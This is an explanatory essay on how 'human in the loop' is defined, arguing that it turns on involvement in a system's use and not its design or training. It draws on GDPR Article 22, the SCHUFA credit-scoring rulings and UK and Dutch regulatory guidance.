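# Defining a human in the loop by involvement in use, not in design or training

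## What "human in the loop" means in law and in machine learning

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in a process that a computer otherwise runs. In machine learning, the phrase usually refers to someone who helps teach a model, for instance by labelling the examples it learns from, whereas in law it usually refers to someone who takes part in deciding a case. Some laws on automated decisions apply only when no person took part in the decision, and others require a person to take part, so whether a law applies or has been followed can depend on who counts as a human in the loop.

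Suppose a company buys a tool to screen job applications. An engineer at the vendor chose which features of an application the tool should weigh and set the score below which it rejects an applicant. A data labeller marked thousands of old applications as strong or weak, and the engineer fitted the model to those marks. A recruiter at the company opens the tool each morning and sees a list of names and scores. If the tool rejects an applicant, all three people have contributed to the rejection, and the labeller's marks may well have mattered more than anything the recruiter did. Which of them, if any, makes the rejection a human decision?

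Whether someone counts as a human in the loop depends on which stage of work the definition covers. Design means choosing a system's purpose, rules, inputs, thresholds and interface before it handles real cases. Training means fitting a model to data, and it includes the work of people who label or rate examples. Use is the period in which the system handles a real person's case, until the outcome takes effect. For the Tuesday applicant, it runs from the arrival of the application to the rejection. The engineer worked in design and training, the labeller in training, and the recruiter works in use. One person can work in two stages. If the old applications included the recruiter's past decisions, the recruiter also helped to train the tool.

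### Teaching the model

Among machine-learning researchers, the standard example of a human in the loop is a person who labels data. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes the usual approach as treating people either as "data-labeling oracles", whose answers the system takes as correct, or as a source of knowledge about the field.

The best-known arrangement is active learning, in which the model selects the examples for people to label. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2023) describes a procedure in which the model ranks a large stock of unlabelled examples by how much each is likely to add to its learning. A person labels the top-ranked examples, which are then added to the training data. This can reduce the cost of labelling, because the model can reach a given level of performance with fewer labels. In the hiring tool, applications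 from people who changed careers late might rank high because the training data contains few of them, and the labeller would label those next. Those applicants received their hiring decisions long ago, and the new labels will not change them.

In one variant, machine teaching, a person breaks a problem into parts and guides the model towards specific knowledge. In another, chatbot developers have people rate or compare answers and then train the model on the ratings. According to *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, in all variants the AI component controls the decision process and people's input steers the model towards a better result.

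Usage in the field is looser than this suggests. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) covers work since 1990 and is mostly about data annotation, repeated labelling and model training, but it also has a part on building and applying whole systems. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that computer scientists apply the same phrase to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could override a hiring recommendation. The confusion can do damage in a contract. A vendor could truthfully say that its tool has humans in the loop, meaning the labellers, and the hiring company's lawyer could take this to mean that somebody looks at each rejection.

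### Taking part in the case

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price define a human in the loop, in the legal sense, as someone "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm".

The words "single, particular" exclude the engineer, whose cut-off score applies to every applicant, and the labeller, whose marks were about other people. "Involved" is much looser, because it does not require the person to have any real effect on the outcome. Whether a law should require more is a separate question.

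The definition covers more than the familiar case of a person checking a machine's answer. A doctor who chooses whether to consult an AI diagnostic tool for a patient is in the loop, and so is a pilot who flies part of the time by hand and leaves the rest to the autopilot. So is a commander who decides against attacking a target that an algorithm has recommended. Crootof and colleagues also include a lawyer who changes the settings of a document search while it is under way. The lawyer counts because the change is made during a particular search and for that search, even though changing settings looks like design work. A recruiter who re-weighted the hiring tool's criteria halfway through filling one post would be in much the same position. Crootof and colleagues say the definition "arguably" also covers any system in which a person can review an automated decision immediately, before it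 takes effect.

In one hiring example, a company's algorithm scans each résumé for certain terms and each video interview for traits such as a willingness to work hard, then rejects applicants who fall short. Humans are "off" the loop if nobody reviews or otherwise oversees the process. For a human to be in the loop, a person must be able to intervene in an individual decision by changing it, approving it or putting it into effect.

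On this account, being able to intervene is enough to be in the loop, but authors disagree about this. Many use a separate term, human on the loop, for a person who supervises a system that produces outcomes by default and who can step in. Crootof and colleagues count that supervisor as a human in the loop, while Baum and Laux keep the two terms separate. Baum and Laux would put a recruiter in the loop if no rejection could go out without the recruiter's approval, because then there is no outcome until a person acts. A recruiter who has an hour to veto a rejection before it goes out automatically would be on the loop. Both recruiters are in the loop under the 2023 definition. Both accounts exclude the labeller, since Baum and Laux also consider only systems in operation and set aside the vendor's design choices.

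Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop by involvement in a system's use, not in its design or training, because they wanted to describe the law as it stands. They found that lawmakers tend to focus on the person involved in a particular decision, who is identifiable and therefore easy to write rules about. As examples, they cite Ben Green's collection of more than forty policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and an Illinois statute that regulates employers who use AI to analyse videos submitted by job applicants. They call the definition misleading as a picture of how these systems work, and do not recommend copying it into a statute without thought.

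### The wording of Article 22

The most discussed of these laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) reprint its Article 22 in full in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

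Processing covers nearly anything an organisation does with personal data. The article expressly includes profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. The hiring tool's score is clearly profiling. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or duties. Turning down a job applicant may not change any right the applicant had, but the effect can still be significant enough for the article to apply. Bygrave (2000) gives a similar example in *Minding the machine*, a study of the GDPR's predecessor. Psychometric tests can fall under the rule even if no applicant gets an offer and everyone's circumstances stay the same.

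Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the recruiter took a real part in the Tuesday rejection, the article does not apply to it, although the rest of the GDPR does. If nobody took part, the article applies, subject to exceptions and safeguards.

Crootof and colleagues read Article 22(3) of the GDPR as treating the human in the loop as someone involved while the algorithm is in use, "as opposed to when it is designed or trained". They give this reading in brackets in footnote 41, after citing the provision, which in certain cases lets a person who has received a solely automated decision obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller". (The controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, here the hiring company.) The footnote gives no argument for the reading and cites no court. The GDPR never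 defines "human in the loop", and Article 22 does not contain the phrase or mention design or training.

The reading is still sensible, because a person asks for intervention in a decision about themselves, and nobody can intervene in a case before it exists. An engineer whose work on the system ended last year did not intervene in a decision made this Tuesday. But the text only partly supports this reading. Goodman and Flaxman remarked in 2016 that the article leaves the exact meaning and nature of the intervention unspecified. Article 22(3) also concerns a person whom the applicant can call in because the decision was automated, while "solely" in Article 22(1) concerns whether anyone took part in making it. Someone who wanted to argue that the engineer's work makes the rejection human would be arguing about "solely", and the history of that word is a better answer to them than footnote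 41, which is a weak one.

### Where "solely" came from

Crootof and colleagues cite Meg Leta Jones's 2017 article *The Right to a Human in the Loop* for its description of the EU's use "of the human in the loop as a regulatory tool". The EU took the tool from France. In *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, Djeffal (2020) traces it to a scandal over a government database called SAFARI. A news report revealed that the French government planned to link its records on each citizen under a single identifier, and the resulting dispute led to a data protection law. The government's 1976 bill barred fully automated decisions in the courts and public administration. Before passing it, legislators extended the ban to private bodies, including employers.

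The final text is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), and its second article is stricter for judges than for everyone else. A court decision that assesses a person's behaviour may not be based on an automated profile at all. Administrative and private decisions may not have such a profile as their *seul fondement*, or only basis, so an employer could use one as long as something else also went into the decision. The word "solely" seems to come from that *seul*.

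French legislators were mostly worried about the future. According to Djeffal's summary, the parliamentary report on the bill mentions "crime coefficients" in the United States and a fear that decisions would lose their humane character. It also warns of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", though it acknowledges that human decisions can be wrong.

Few countries followed France until the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15 required member states to pass laws giving people a right against significant decisions "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". Bygrave quotes the European Commission's reasons for its drafts. In 1990 it wrote that people lose the capacity to influence an institution's decisions if the institution goes only by their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a machine's result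 looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

Both reasons point to a person who is there when the case comes up. The Tuesday applicant might persuade the recruiter, but cannot influence an engineer who never hears of the application. The Commission also thought in 1992 that an employer would violate the principle by rejecting a job-seeker solely on the basis of a computerised psychological test. People write such tests, but the Commission evidently did not think that their work made the rejection a human one.

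Bygrave argued that "solely", read very strictly, would cover few decisions or none, because people create the programs. That reading would deprive Article 15 "of any practical effect", so the word must have a relative meaning that depends on whether a person had real influence on the outcome of the particular process. Jones likewise writes in *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015) that "humans will always be in the loop", in the wide sense that automation and people depend on each other. If that wide sense applied to Article 22(1), the right would protect nobody.

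Bygrave's analysis of profiling also supports drawing the line at use. Profiling involves generating a profile by finding patterns in data, then applying it to a person. Article 15 on its face restricted only the application. The drafters could have restricted generation too, since the original proposal for a directive on telecommunications privacy restricted the creation of subscriber profiles.

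Elsewhere in the same article, however, Bygrave asks whether software that responds to a visitor's data with no person present has made a "decision" at all. One possible answer is that there is a human decision-maker, namely whoever is responsible for programming the software. The programmer would then count as a decision-maker when the question is whether there was a decision, but not when the question is whether it was solely automated. That is awkward, though perhaps no worse than that, because both answers serve to preserve the right.

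The GDPR kept the word "solely" after a dispute about it. The European Parliament's 2014 version would have barred profiling with significant effects if it rested "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required a human assessment. Under that wording, a rejection based mostly on the tool's score would have been unlawful even if the recruiter had played some small part. Djeffal recounts that the final text was a compromise that omitted "predominantly". The compromise also dropped the Directive's condition that the data be intended to evaluate personal aspects.

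The reasons for the rule had widened by then. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a 2024 article about medical decisions, lists technical defects and unfair discrimination among the concerns behind Article 22. A test based on use suits these concerns less well than the older ones. If the labeller marked down applications from women, the recruiter is unlikely to notice it in a single file, and the test leaves out the people involved in design or training who could have noticed it.

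The GDPR may soon change again. Member states agreed their position on amendments in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the EU institutions come next. The 2016 wording remains in force until those negotiations produce a new law.

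## Choosing the decision to be judged

Anyone applying the definition of a human in the loop first needs to specify the decision, because the same person, doing the same thing, can be in the loop for one decision and outside it for another.

Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with an elevator, an example they take from Jones. If the task is to move the car after someone requests a floor, no human is in the loop, because buildings no longer employ elevator operators. If the task also includes choosing the floor and deciding when to call the car, the passenger is in the loop and makes most of the decisions. The elevator and the passenger are the same under both descriptions. A law requiring a human in the loop of every elevator would change nothing under the wider description, but would require buildings to employ operators again under the narrower one.

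Weapons raise the same problem with more at stake. In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that a definition of autonomous weapons should be based on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, and that autonomy in movement or navigation was irrelevant. Crootof and colleagues object that this leaves out everyone who builds, trains or uses a system that only recommends targets, although its recommendations can also get people killed. Whoever describes the task largely decides who counts as a human in the loop, before anyone examines what a particular person did. A company that wants to report human involvement therefore has a reason to describe the task broadly.

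### Working back from the outcome

It helps to start by writing down the outcome, the person it affects and the moment it takes effect. "Recruitment" and "screening" are too vague to be outcomes. "The company rejected this applicant for this post when the email went out on Tuesday morning" is specific enough. Naming one person matters because a company may review most rejections carefully and still have sent this one without anyone looking at it.

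A score may take effect long after it is calculated, since it can sit in a database for months without consequences. In *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), a person wanted to stop a credit agency from calculating scores automatically. Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) held that a score has no adverse effect on anyone until a third party learns of it. In the hiring example, the tool may score the application on Sunday night, but the score takes effect only when something follows from it, such as the application dropping off the recruiter's list.

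Next, list every earlier step that narrowed what could still happen. For the Tuesday applicant, the tool picked out terms from the application, computed a score, compared it with the cut-off, ranked whoever was left and showed the recruiter the ranking. (Whether the engineer who set the cut-off acted too early to count is a separate question, about timing.)

The next question is whether each step already settles the outcome for some applicants. The cut-off does, because it excludes everyone below it regardless of what the recruiter would have thought of them. The ranking may do so too. For example, 200 applications might pass the cut-off, and the recruiter might read from the top until there are ten people to interview, which usually happens at around the fortieth application. The recruiter could read on to the applicant ranked 180th, but in practice the ranking rules that applicant out about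 as surely as a cut-off would.

If a step settles the matter for someone, the assessor treats it as a decision about that person and asks who took part in it. If it leaves the matter open, the assessor moves on to the next step. A single rejection can contain more than one decision, and different organisations may have made them. The GDPR does not prescribe this method, but the court used similar reasoning in the leading judgment on Article 22.

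### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. Its score estimates the probability that someone will, for example, repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates it by placing the person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as that group has.

A bank refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden,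 which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score could itself be a solely automated decision.

SCHUFA's argument matches how people normally speak. A bank that turns someone down has made a decision, and a company that sends the bank a number has helped it decide. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, cited Bygrave's view that deciding about a person means adopting a stance towards them, which differs from preparing or supporting a decision. Writing shortly before the judgment, they still favoured a broader reading, partly because under recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a decision "may include a measure". They acknowledged the objection that if every automated recommendation is a decision, the word "solely" no longer excludes anything.

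The CJEU ruled against SCHUFA in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The Court read "decision" in Article 22(1) as broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. It discussed "solely" in one paragraph, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the question referred to the Court described the calculation as automated.

Most of the argument was about whether the score affected the person significantly enough. The Wiesbaden court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The CJEU held that, on those facts, the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, so calculating it is itself a decision that significantly affects the person.

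Under this reasoning, the bank's employees do not count as humans in the loop. An employee who considered OQ's file might be in the loop if the decision is the refusal of the loan. But if the decision is the score, that employee became involved only after it was made, and nobody was in the loop. The Court asked how far the bank's action depended on the score, and did not have to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had read the file.

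The Court was also worried about a gap in protection that could have left OQ without an explanation of the score. If the bank alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because the right to information about the logic of an automated decision would not apply to it. The bank could not explain the score either, because a lender generally does not have the information needed to do so.

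The "draws strongly" test partly answers the objection about "solely". The word still excludes some scores, because a score that a lender really weighs against other things is not a decision. But whether an agency has made a decision then depends on what another company does with its score afterwards. The Court also did not say how strongly the lender must draw on the score for it to count as a decision.

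### Proving that the lender followed the score

Courts in Germany and Austria have since disagreed about what a person has to prove. A rejected borrower rarely knows how the lender reached its decision, and the agency may not know either.

In November 2025, the Wiesbaden court ruled in OQ's own case that SCHUFA owed her an individual explanation, as PPC Land reports in *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. She had applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. TeamBank said the score was one factor among many, including income and existing debts. The court still applied Article 22, because TeamBank requested the score for every application and the score came from a model made specially for this type of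 loan. The court thought such a model was bound to carry substantial weight. It allowed an appeal.

The regional court in Bayreuth eased claimants' burden of proof with a presumption. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a series of banks had refused a woman small consumer loans. The court required her to show that particular lenders had refused particular loans. It then presumed that lenders who pay for scores are strongly guided by them, and left the agency to prove otherwise. The judges thought it would be highly unusual, in largely automated mass lending, for anyone to re-examine a refusal after a bad score. For large loans, they expected even a good score to be only one criterion among several. The agency replied that its contracts forbid customers to process the score automatically, but it offered no evidence of how its customers actually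 decided. The court awarded €3,000 in damages.

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a 2024 ruling from Leipzig that required only an abstract risk that the score would determine the outcome. SCHUFA announced it would appeal the first-instance rulings.

Higher regional courts have been much stricter. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) requires claimants to identify a decision that rested substantially on the score. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) is a preliminary order announcing that the judges intended to dismiss an appeal. They refused to shift the burden of proof to the agency, because an agency can neither observe nor answer for a third party's reasoning. The claimant had only a vague suspicion that a low score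 had prevented them from getting a tenancy, and the judges pointed out that another applicant might have offered more rent.

That result seems right on the facts, but one part of the Bamberg reasoning is harder to defend. The judges wanted proof that the score alone could harm the claimant, without a third party stepping in on its own responsibility. But a bank also stood between SCHUFA and OQ. The two rulings are compatible only if a bank that almost always follows the score is not really acting on its own responsibility, and the Bamberg judges did not say that.

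Part of the trouble may be that the German text of the CJEU's judgment uses one rather demanding word, *maßgeblich*, for both "strongly" and "determining". In English, a lender can draw strongly on a score that does not determine the result, but a German judge would not find that distinction in the wording.

Austria's highest administrative court has also required a specific decision. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. Such companies check scores before letting customers pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court found that this was enough to give him a right to an explanation from the credit agency. The agency questioned whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision about him. In June 2026 the higher court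 agreed with the agency and set the judgment aside, because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about the man, or how that decision had affected him.

Requiring a particular outcome for a particular person fits the method of working back from the outcome, but it does not explain why the claimant should also have to prove how the lender reached its decision. Bayreuth's division of the burden of proof seems better, because people know whether a lender refused them, and the agency can ask its customers how they use its scores.

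The disagreement in Germany may not last. Ad Hoc News (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice heard a SCHUFA case in June 2026. The judges indicated that the full right to information applies only to automated decision-making, and that calculating a score does not necessarily qualify. Their ruling, scheduled for 21 October 2026, will be worth reading before bringing a claim in Germany. Legislators have also tried to settle the matter with a new provision on scoring, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. An earlier attempt lapsed with the previous parliament. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, welcomed the aim of the new draft but complained that it still failed to provide legal certainty.

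Until the law is clearer, a complainant can sensibly name both companies involved, since an outsider usually cannot tell whose step was the decision. The complaint in Datenschutzbehörde (2025), a ruling by the Austrian data protection authority, was against both the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier.

### Decisions made in stages

SCHUFA's case had two main steps, a score and a refusal. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, had already considered longer processes that mix automated and manual stages. In an abstract for a talk at Cambridge's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law (2020), Binns listed three typical roles for the automated part: supporting a decision, triage, and consolidating decisions that people have made. In triage, software sorts cases and sends only some to a person. This causes particular difficulty here because the person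 may be careful and have real authority, yet never see the cases of most people affected.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 loan applicants. Its own model scores them all, and the system immediately refuses the 600 with the lowest scores. A loan officer reads the other 400 files, phones some applicants, approves 320 loans and refuses 80. The lender tells its regulator that an experienced officer makes its lending decisions. That is true of 400 applications, but the officer considered only 80 of the 680 refused applicants, or about 12%.

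| Decision named | Is the officer in the loop? |
|---|---|
| How the lender handles its 1,000 applications | The definition gives no answer, because this is not a single decision |
| The refusal of one of the 600 | No |
| The refusal of one of the 80 | Yes |
| The scoring of one of the 80 | No |

Binns and Veale's first concern was that a process can have adequate human input overall but leave out a subset of people. If the decision being judged is one person's refusal, it is fairly clear that no human took part in the 600 refusals, unless applying a fixed cut-off doesn't count as a decision. The CJEU did not deal with this kind of selective automation. But Article 22 gives its right to each individual, so the officer's work on 400 other files does not count as human involvement in the decision about someone whose file the officer never saw.

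It is less clear whether the model made a significant decision about the 320 people who got their loans. If a potential effect is enough, it did, because it could have eliminated any of them. If only actual effects count, the model's scores were decisions about the 600, and perhaps about some of the 80. Binns and Veale raised this question in 2021, and the CJEU did not clearly answer it. The Austrian court has since rejected the view that a mere possibility of harm is enough. On that approach, a successful borrower probably cannot use the right to an explanation of an automated decision to find out how close they came to a refusal.

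An earlier stage can also remove options without removing the applicant. Suppose someone asks for €5,000, but the software limits the officer to offering €2,000 because of the score. The officer considers the file properly and offers €2,000. A person was in the loop for that offer, but not for ruling out the larger loan. Under the judgment in OQ's case, an earlier step can be a decision if it plays a determining role in what follows. It is therefore no longer safe to read Article 22 as covering only the last step in a chain, as Crootof and colleagues did some months before the judgment.

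Weaker influences are harder to identify. Hildebrandt's (2022) review of the article in Jotwell gives the example of software that estimates how much a person is willing to pay, with the estimates then informing human decisions on insurance, housing, credit or recruitment. Suppose the loan officer sees five such estimates, each of which shifts the officer's view slightly. None plays a determining role alone, but together they may leave the officer little to decide. A court that applied the "draws strongly" test to each estimate separately would find no automated decision.

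The lender might respond to criticism by hiring a second officer for the 600 low scorers. This officer sees the score at the top of each file and refuses 594 of the applicants. Every applicant now has a human in the loop in the bare sense of the definition. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn about arrangements like this, in which the law relies on a human decision that a machine in fact directs. The 99% refusal rate also closely resembles the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA judgment, although it does not prove that the officer followed the score, since these applicants may have been poor risks by any measure.

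If an outside agency had supplied the score, a court could treat the score itself as the decision, and the second officer would then make no difference. It is less certain that a court could do this when the model is the lender's own. The CJEU's concern about circumvention arose in a three-party case where the company that refused the loan could not explain the score. Here the lender has both the model and the file. The Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on the number of companies, but a court that treated the refusal as the only decision would have to ask whether the second officer's involvement was real.

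Triage by public authorities often works the other way round, with the software picking out people for closer attention. SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, produced risk reports on individuals. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the campaigners who challenged SyRI argued that submitting such a report was a decision under Article 22. The Dutch court agreed that this had a significant effect on the person, though not a legal one, and left open whether it met the article's definition of an automated decision. Whether a human is in the loop again depends on which outcome is treated as the decision. An official who investigates the case before stopping payment may well be in the loop if the outcome is the loss of a benefit, but if it is being singled out as a suspected fraudster, the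 official comes in only after it has happened.

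## Sorting people into design, training and use

After naming the decision, the assessor determines whether each person's work takes place during design, training or use. A person is involved in use, and so can be a human in the loop, if they act on the particular case before the outcome takes effect and while someone can still change it.

To pass the test, a person must act before the outcome takes effect and while someone can still change it. Suppose the Tuesday applicant's rejection email goes out at nine in the morning. The company holds no interviews until Friday, so a manager could still put the applicant back on the list on Thursday, but the manager fails the test for that rejection because it took effect two days earlier. A recruiter who opens the file at eight on Tuesday, before the email goes out, also fails if the tool locked its list at midnight on Monday, because the recruiter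 can no longer stop the rejection.

The requirement to act on this case excludes the engineer and the labeller, as the words "single, particular" did in the 2023 definition.

### The UK regulator's draft

The UK has the clearest official statement of a timing test. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

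The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that a person must be involved in automated decision-making (ADM) before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, and while that person can still change what the system recommends. The reviewer must also meet criteria for training, discretion and authority.

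Under the draft, designing or building a system does not by itself count as meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before any real decision and so "cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome". Entering data does not count either if the system then makes the decision. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, since some decisions will go out unchecked.

In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning, so a human is involved in the decision. In another, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. A person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result, so no human is involved in the original decision.

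The guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, and the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) warned that the text might still change. Regulations in force since 12 May also require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. On 30 September a new body took over the regulator's functions, as the government announced in DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body still had not issued the final guidance by 13 November, when it described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The final version may or may not keep the lines on design, data entry and spot checks. The line on design is probably the safest, because it follows naturally from the statute's words about "the taking of the decision".

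Organisations seem to need the guidance. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The UK test sets the latest point at which a person can act. The Dutch Data Protection Authority has also asked how early the person comes in. Its consultation text, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that gives a teacher several data points to draw a conclusion from. The teacher who receives the label can only check it afterwards. The regulator thinks such a check may mean less, especially if nobody can see how the algorithm reached its output, because the decision has "essentially already been made". It accepts that a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful. The final guidance of July 2025 still requires human intervention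 to be appropriately timed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

A recruiter who sees an application only after the tool has marked it "reject" can pass the UK's timing test with only a minute left, but a Dutch inspector would still have reason to ask whether a minute was enough for a meaningful review.

### Testing the reason for leaving designers out

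The ICO reaches a sound conclusion about designers but gives a weak reason for it. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the engineer raises the cut-off from 60 to 65. If 70 applicants scored between the two, the engineer has changed 70 specific outcomes, which may be more than the recruiter changes in a year. When Crootof and colleagues list the people who shape what a self-driving car does, they start with the engineers who program its confidence thresholds and frame its tolerance for risk.

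The argument still fails if it relies on the word "directly" or on design happening "long before" the decision. The engineer's influence passes through software, but so does the recruiter's, because the recruiter clicks a button and the tool sends the email. An engineer who changes the cut-off minutes before the decision still hasn't considered anyone's application.

A better reason is that the engineer's choice could not take account of the applicant's circumstances. Suppose the applicant left work for two years to care for a parent, and the tool marks down employment gaps. The engineer chose the cut-off without knowing this, whereas the recruiter might read about the parent and decide that the gap doesn't matter. The Dutch Data Protection Authority similarly reads Article 22 as implying a division of labour in which algorithms reflect general patterns and people attend to individual circumstances.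 In one of its examples, an algorithm treats a very large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma. In another, an address field is empty, possibly because the authorities are keeping the person's address secret for protection.

A fair objection to the timing test is that designers can think about circumstances too. The engineer could have set the tool to ignore gaps that applicants explain by caring duties, and the applicant would then have been better off with a thoughtful engineer and no recruiter than with a careless engineer and a bored recruiter. The Dutch text acknowledges that developers choose in advance which situations and exceptions to provide for. But an exception is another general rule, and it helps only the people whose situation somebody foresaw. An exception for carers will not help if the tool misread the dates on this one application. The timing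 test identifies who was in a position to notice that mistake, not who did the applicant more good.

Responsiveness also sorts some cases that job titles get wrong. If the engineer opens the Tuesday applicant's file on Monday night and corrects dates the tool misread before the email goes out, the engineer is working in use for that applicant. If a company writes a scoring formula to choose between three named candidates for one promotion, whoever picks the weights knows exactly whom the weights will affect, so it would be odd to call that person only a designer. The ICO's "long before any real-world decisions" describes the ordinary case, in which a vendor builds a tool for people it will never hear of.

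An assistant who types a paper application into the tool on Friday passes the test on timing, because they act on this case before the outcome takes effect. The ICO leaves the assistant out because entering data is not deciding anything, so "act on this case" has to mean acting on its outcome. That seems right for plain typing. It is less clear for an assistant who has to judge whether eight months of unpaid work belongs in the box for experience, when the tool rejects everyone with less than a year. That judgement responds to the applicant and may settle the result, so an assessor working back from the outcome would have to treat it as a separate step.

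### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop by a person's causal role. They compare a person in the loop, without whom the process has no effective output, to a gate. A person on the loop is a supervisor, whom they compare to a switch because the supervisor can step in to prevent, modify or override an output, or to change the process itself.

Baum and Laux place the boundary between the two at the step from level five to level six on a familiar scale of automation levels from 2000. At level five, a computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and then goes ahead. On the scale this is one more step towards automation, but they see it as a change in the kind of role the human has. If a recruiter goes home sick, the rejections still go out on time at level six, whereas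 at level five the applications wait until somebody approves the results.

The word "effective" matters in the definition. A tool may finish its calculation on Sunday without human help, but if the rejection has no force until the recruiter signs it off, the recruiter is in the loop, even if they approve everything unread. Baum and Laux therefore keep a separate term, "human overseer", for a person with the preparation and position to monitor a system and substantially reduce its risks. They class overseers as people on the loop, and think a well-prepared overseer may protect people better than someone who must click "approve" on every case.

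A supervisor can also become necessary to one result without being necessary to the process. Suppose a team leader has an hour to veto each day's 50 rejections and stops two of them. The other 48 take effect without any action by the team leader, who is therefore on the loop of the process. But the two applicants avoided rejection because the team leader acted, so the team leader is in the loop for those two outcomes.

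Baum and Laux then divide supervision by when it happens:

- Synchronous supervision takes place while the person can still change the decision in hand, like the team leader's hour.
- Asynchronous supervision comes later, for example in a weekly audit. It can lead to new settings or to retraining, but it affects future decisions.
- Anticipatory supervision consists of setting limits before the system handles the cases. A driver may have no time to overrule a car's emergency brake, but may be able to adjust beforehand how sensitive it is.

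Only a synchronous supervisor can become necessary to a particular outcome while the system is in use, so a test based on necessity gives much the same result as the timing test.

Anticipatory supervision looks a lot like design, since every design choice also limits what a system will do later. Baum and Laux distinguish the two using roles from the EU's AI Act. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it, while the deployer uses it. The provider's runtime lasts from the first deployment until the system's retirement. The deployer's runtime covers only the periods when the system is processing cases. Between those periods, the hiring company, as deployer, can inspect the results and change the settings. This is design work from the company's point of view, but it falls within the provider's runtime.

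A choice counts as anticipatory supervision and not as design only if it is made within the provider's runtime, is aimed at a live process, and concerns a particular setting in which someone uses the system. Most importantly, the person must be able to observe the system's behavior and revise the choice. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is design. An HR manager who sets the cut-off for warehouse jobs, checks the results every month and adjusts the cut-off would be exercising anticipatory supervision.

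This distinction is less clear than it looks, because software vendors can revisit nearly everything. An engineer who tunes the tool for one client and updates it each month seems to meet all the conditions while doing what most people would call design. But this matters little for deciding who took part in the Tuesday rejection. Neither the engineer nor the HR manager looked at the application, and Baum and Laux agree that an anticipatory supervisor cannot become necessary to an individual outcome in the way a synchronous one can.

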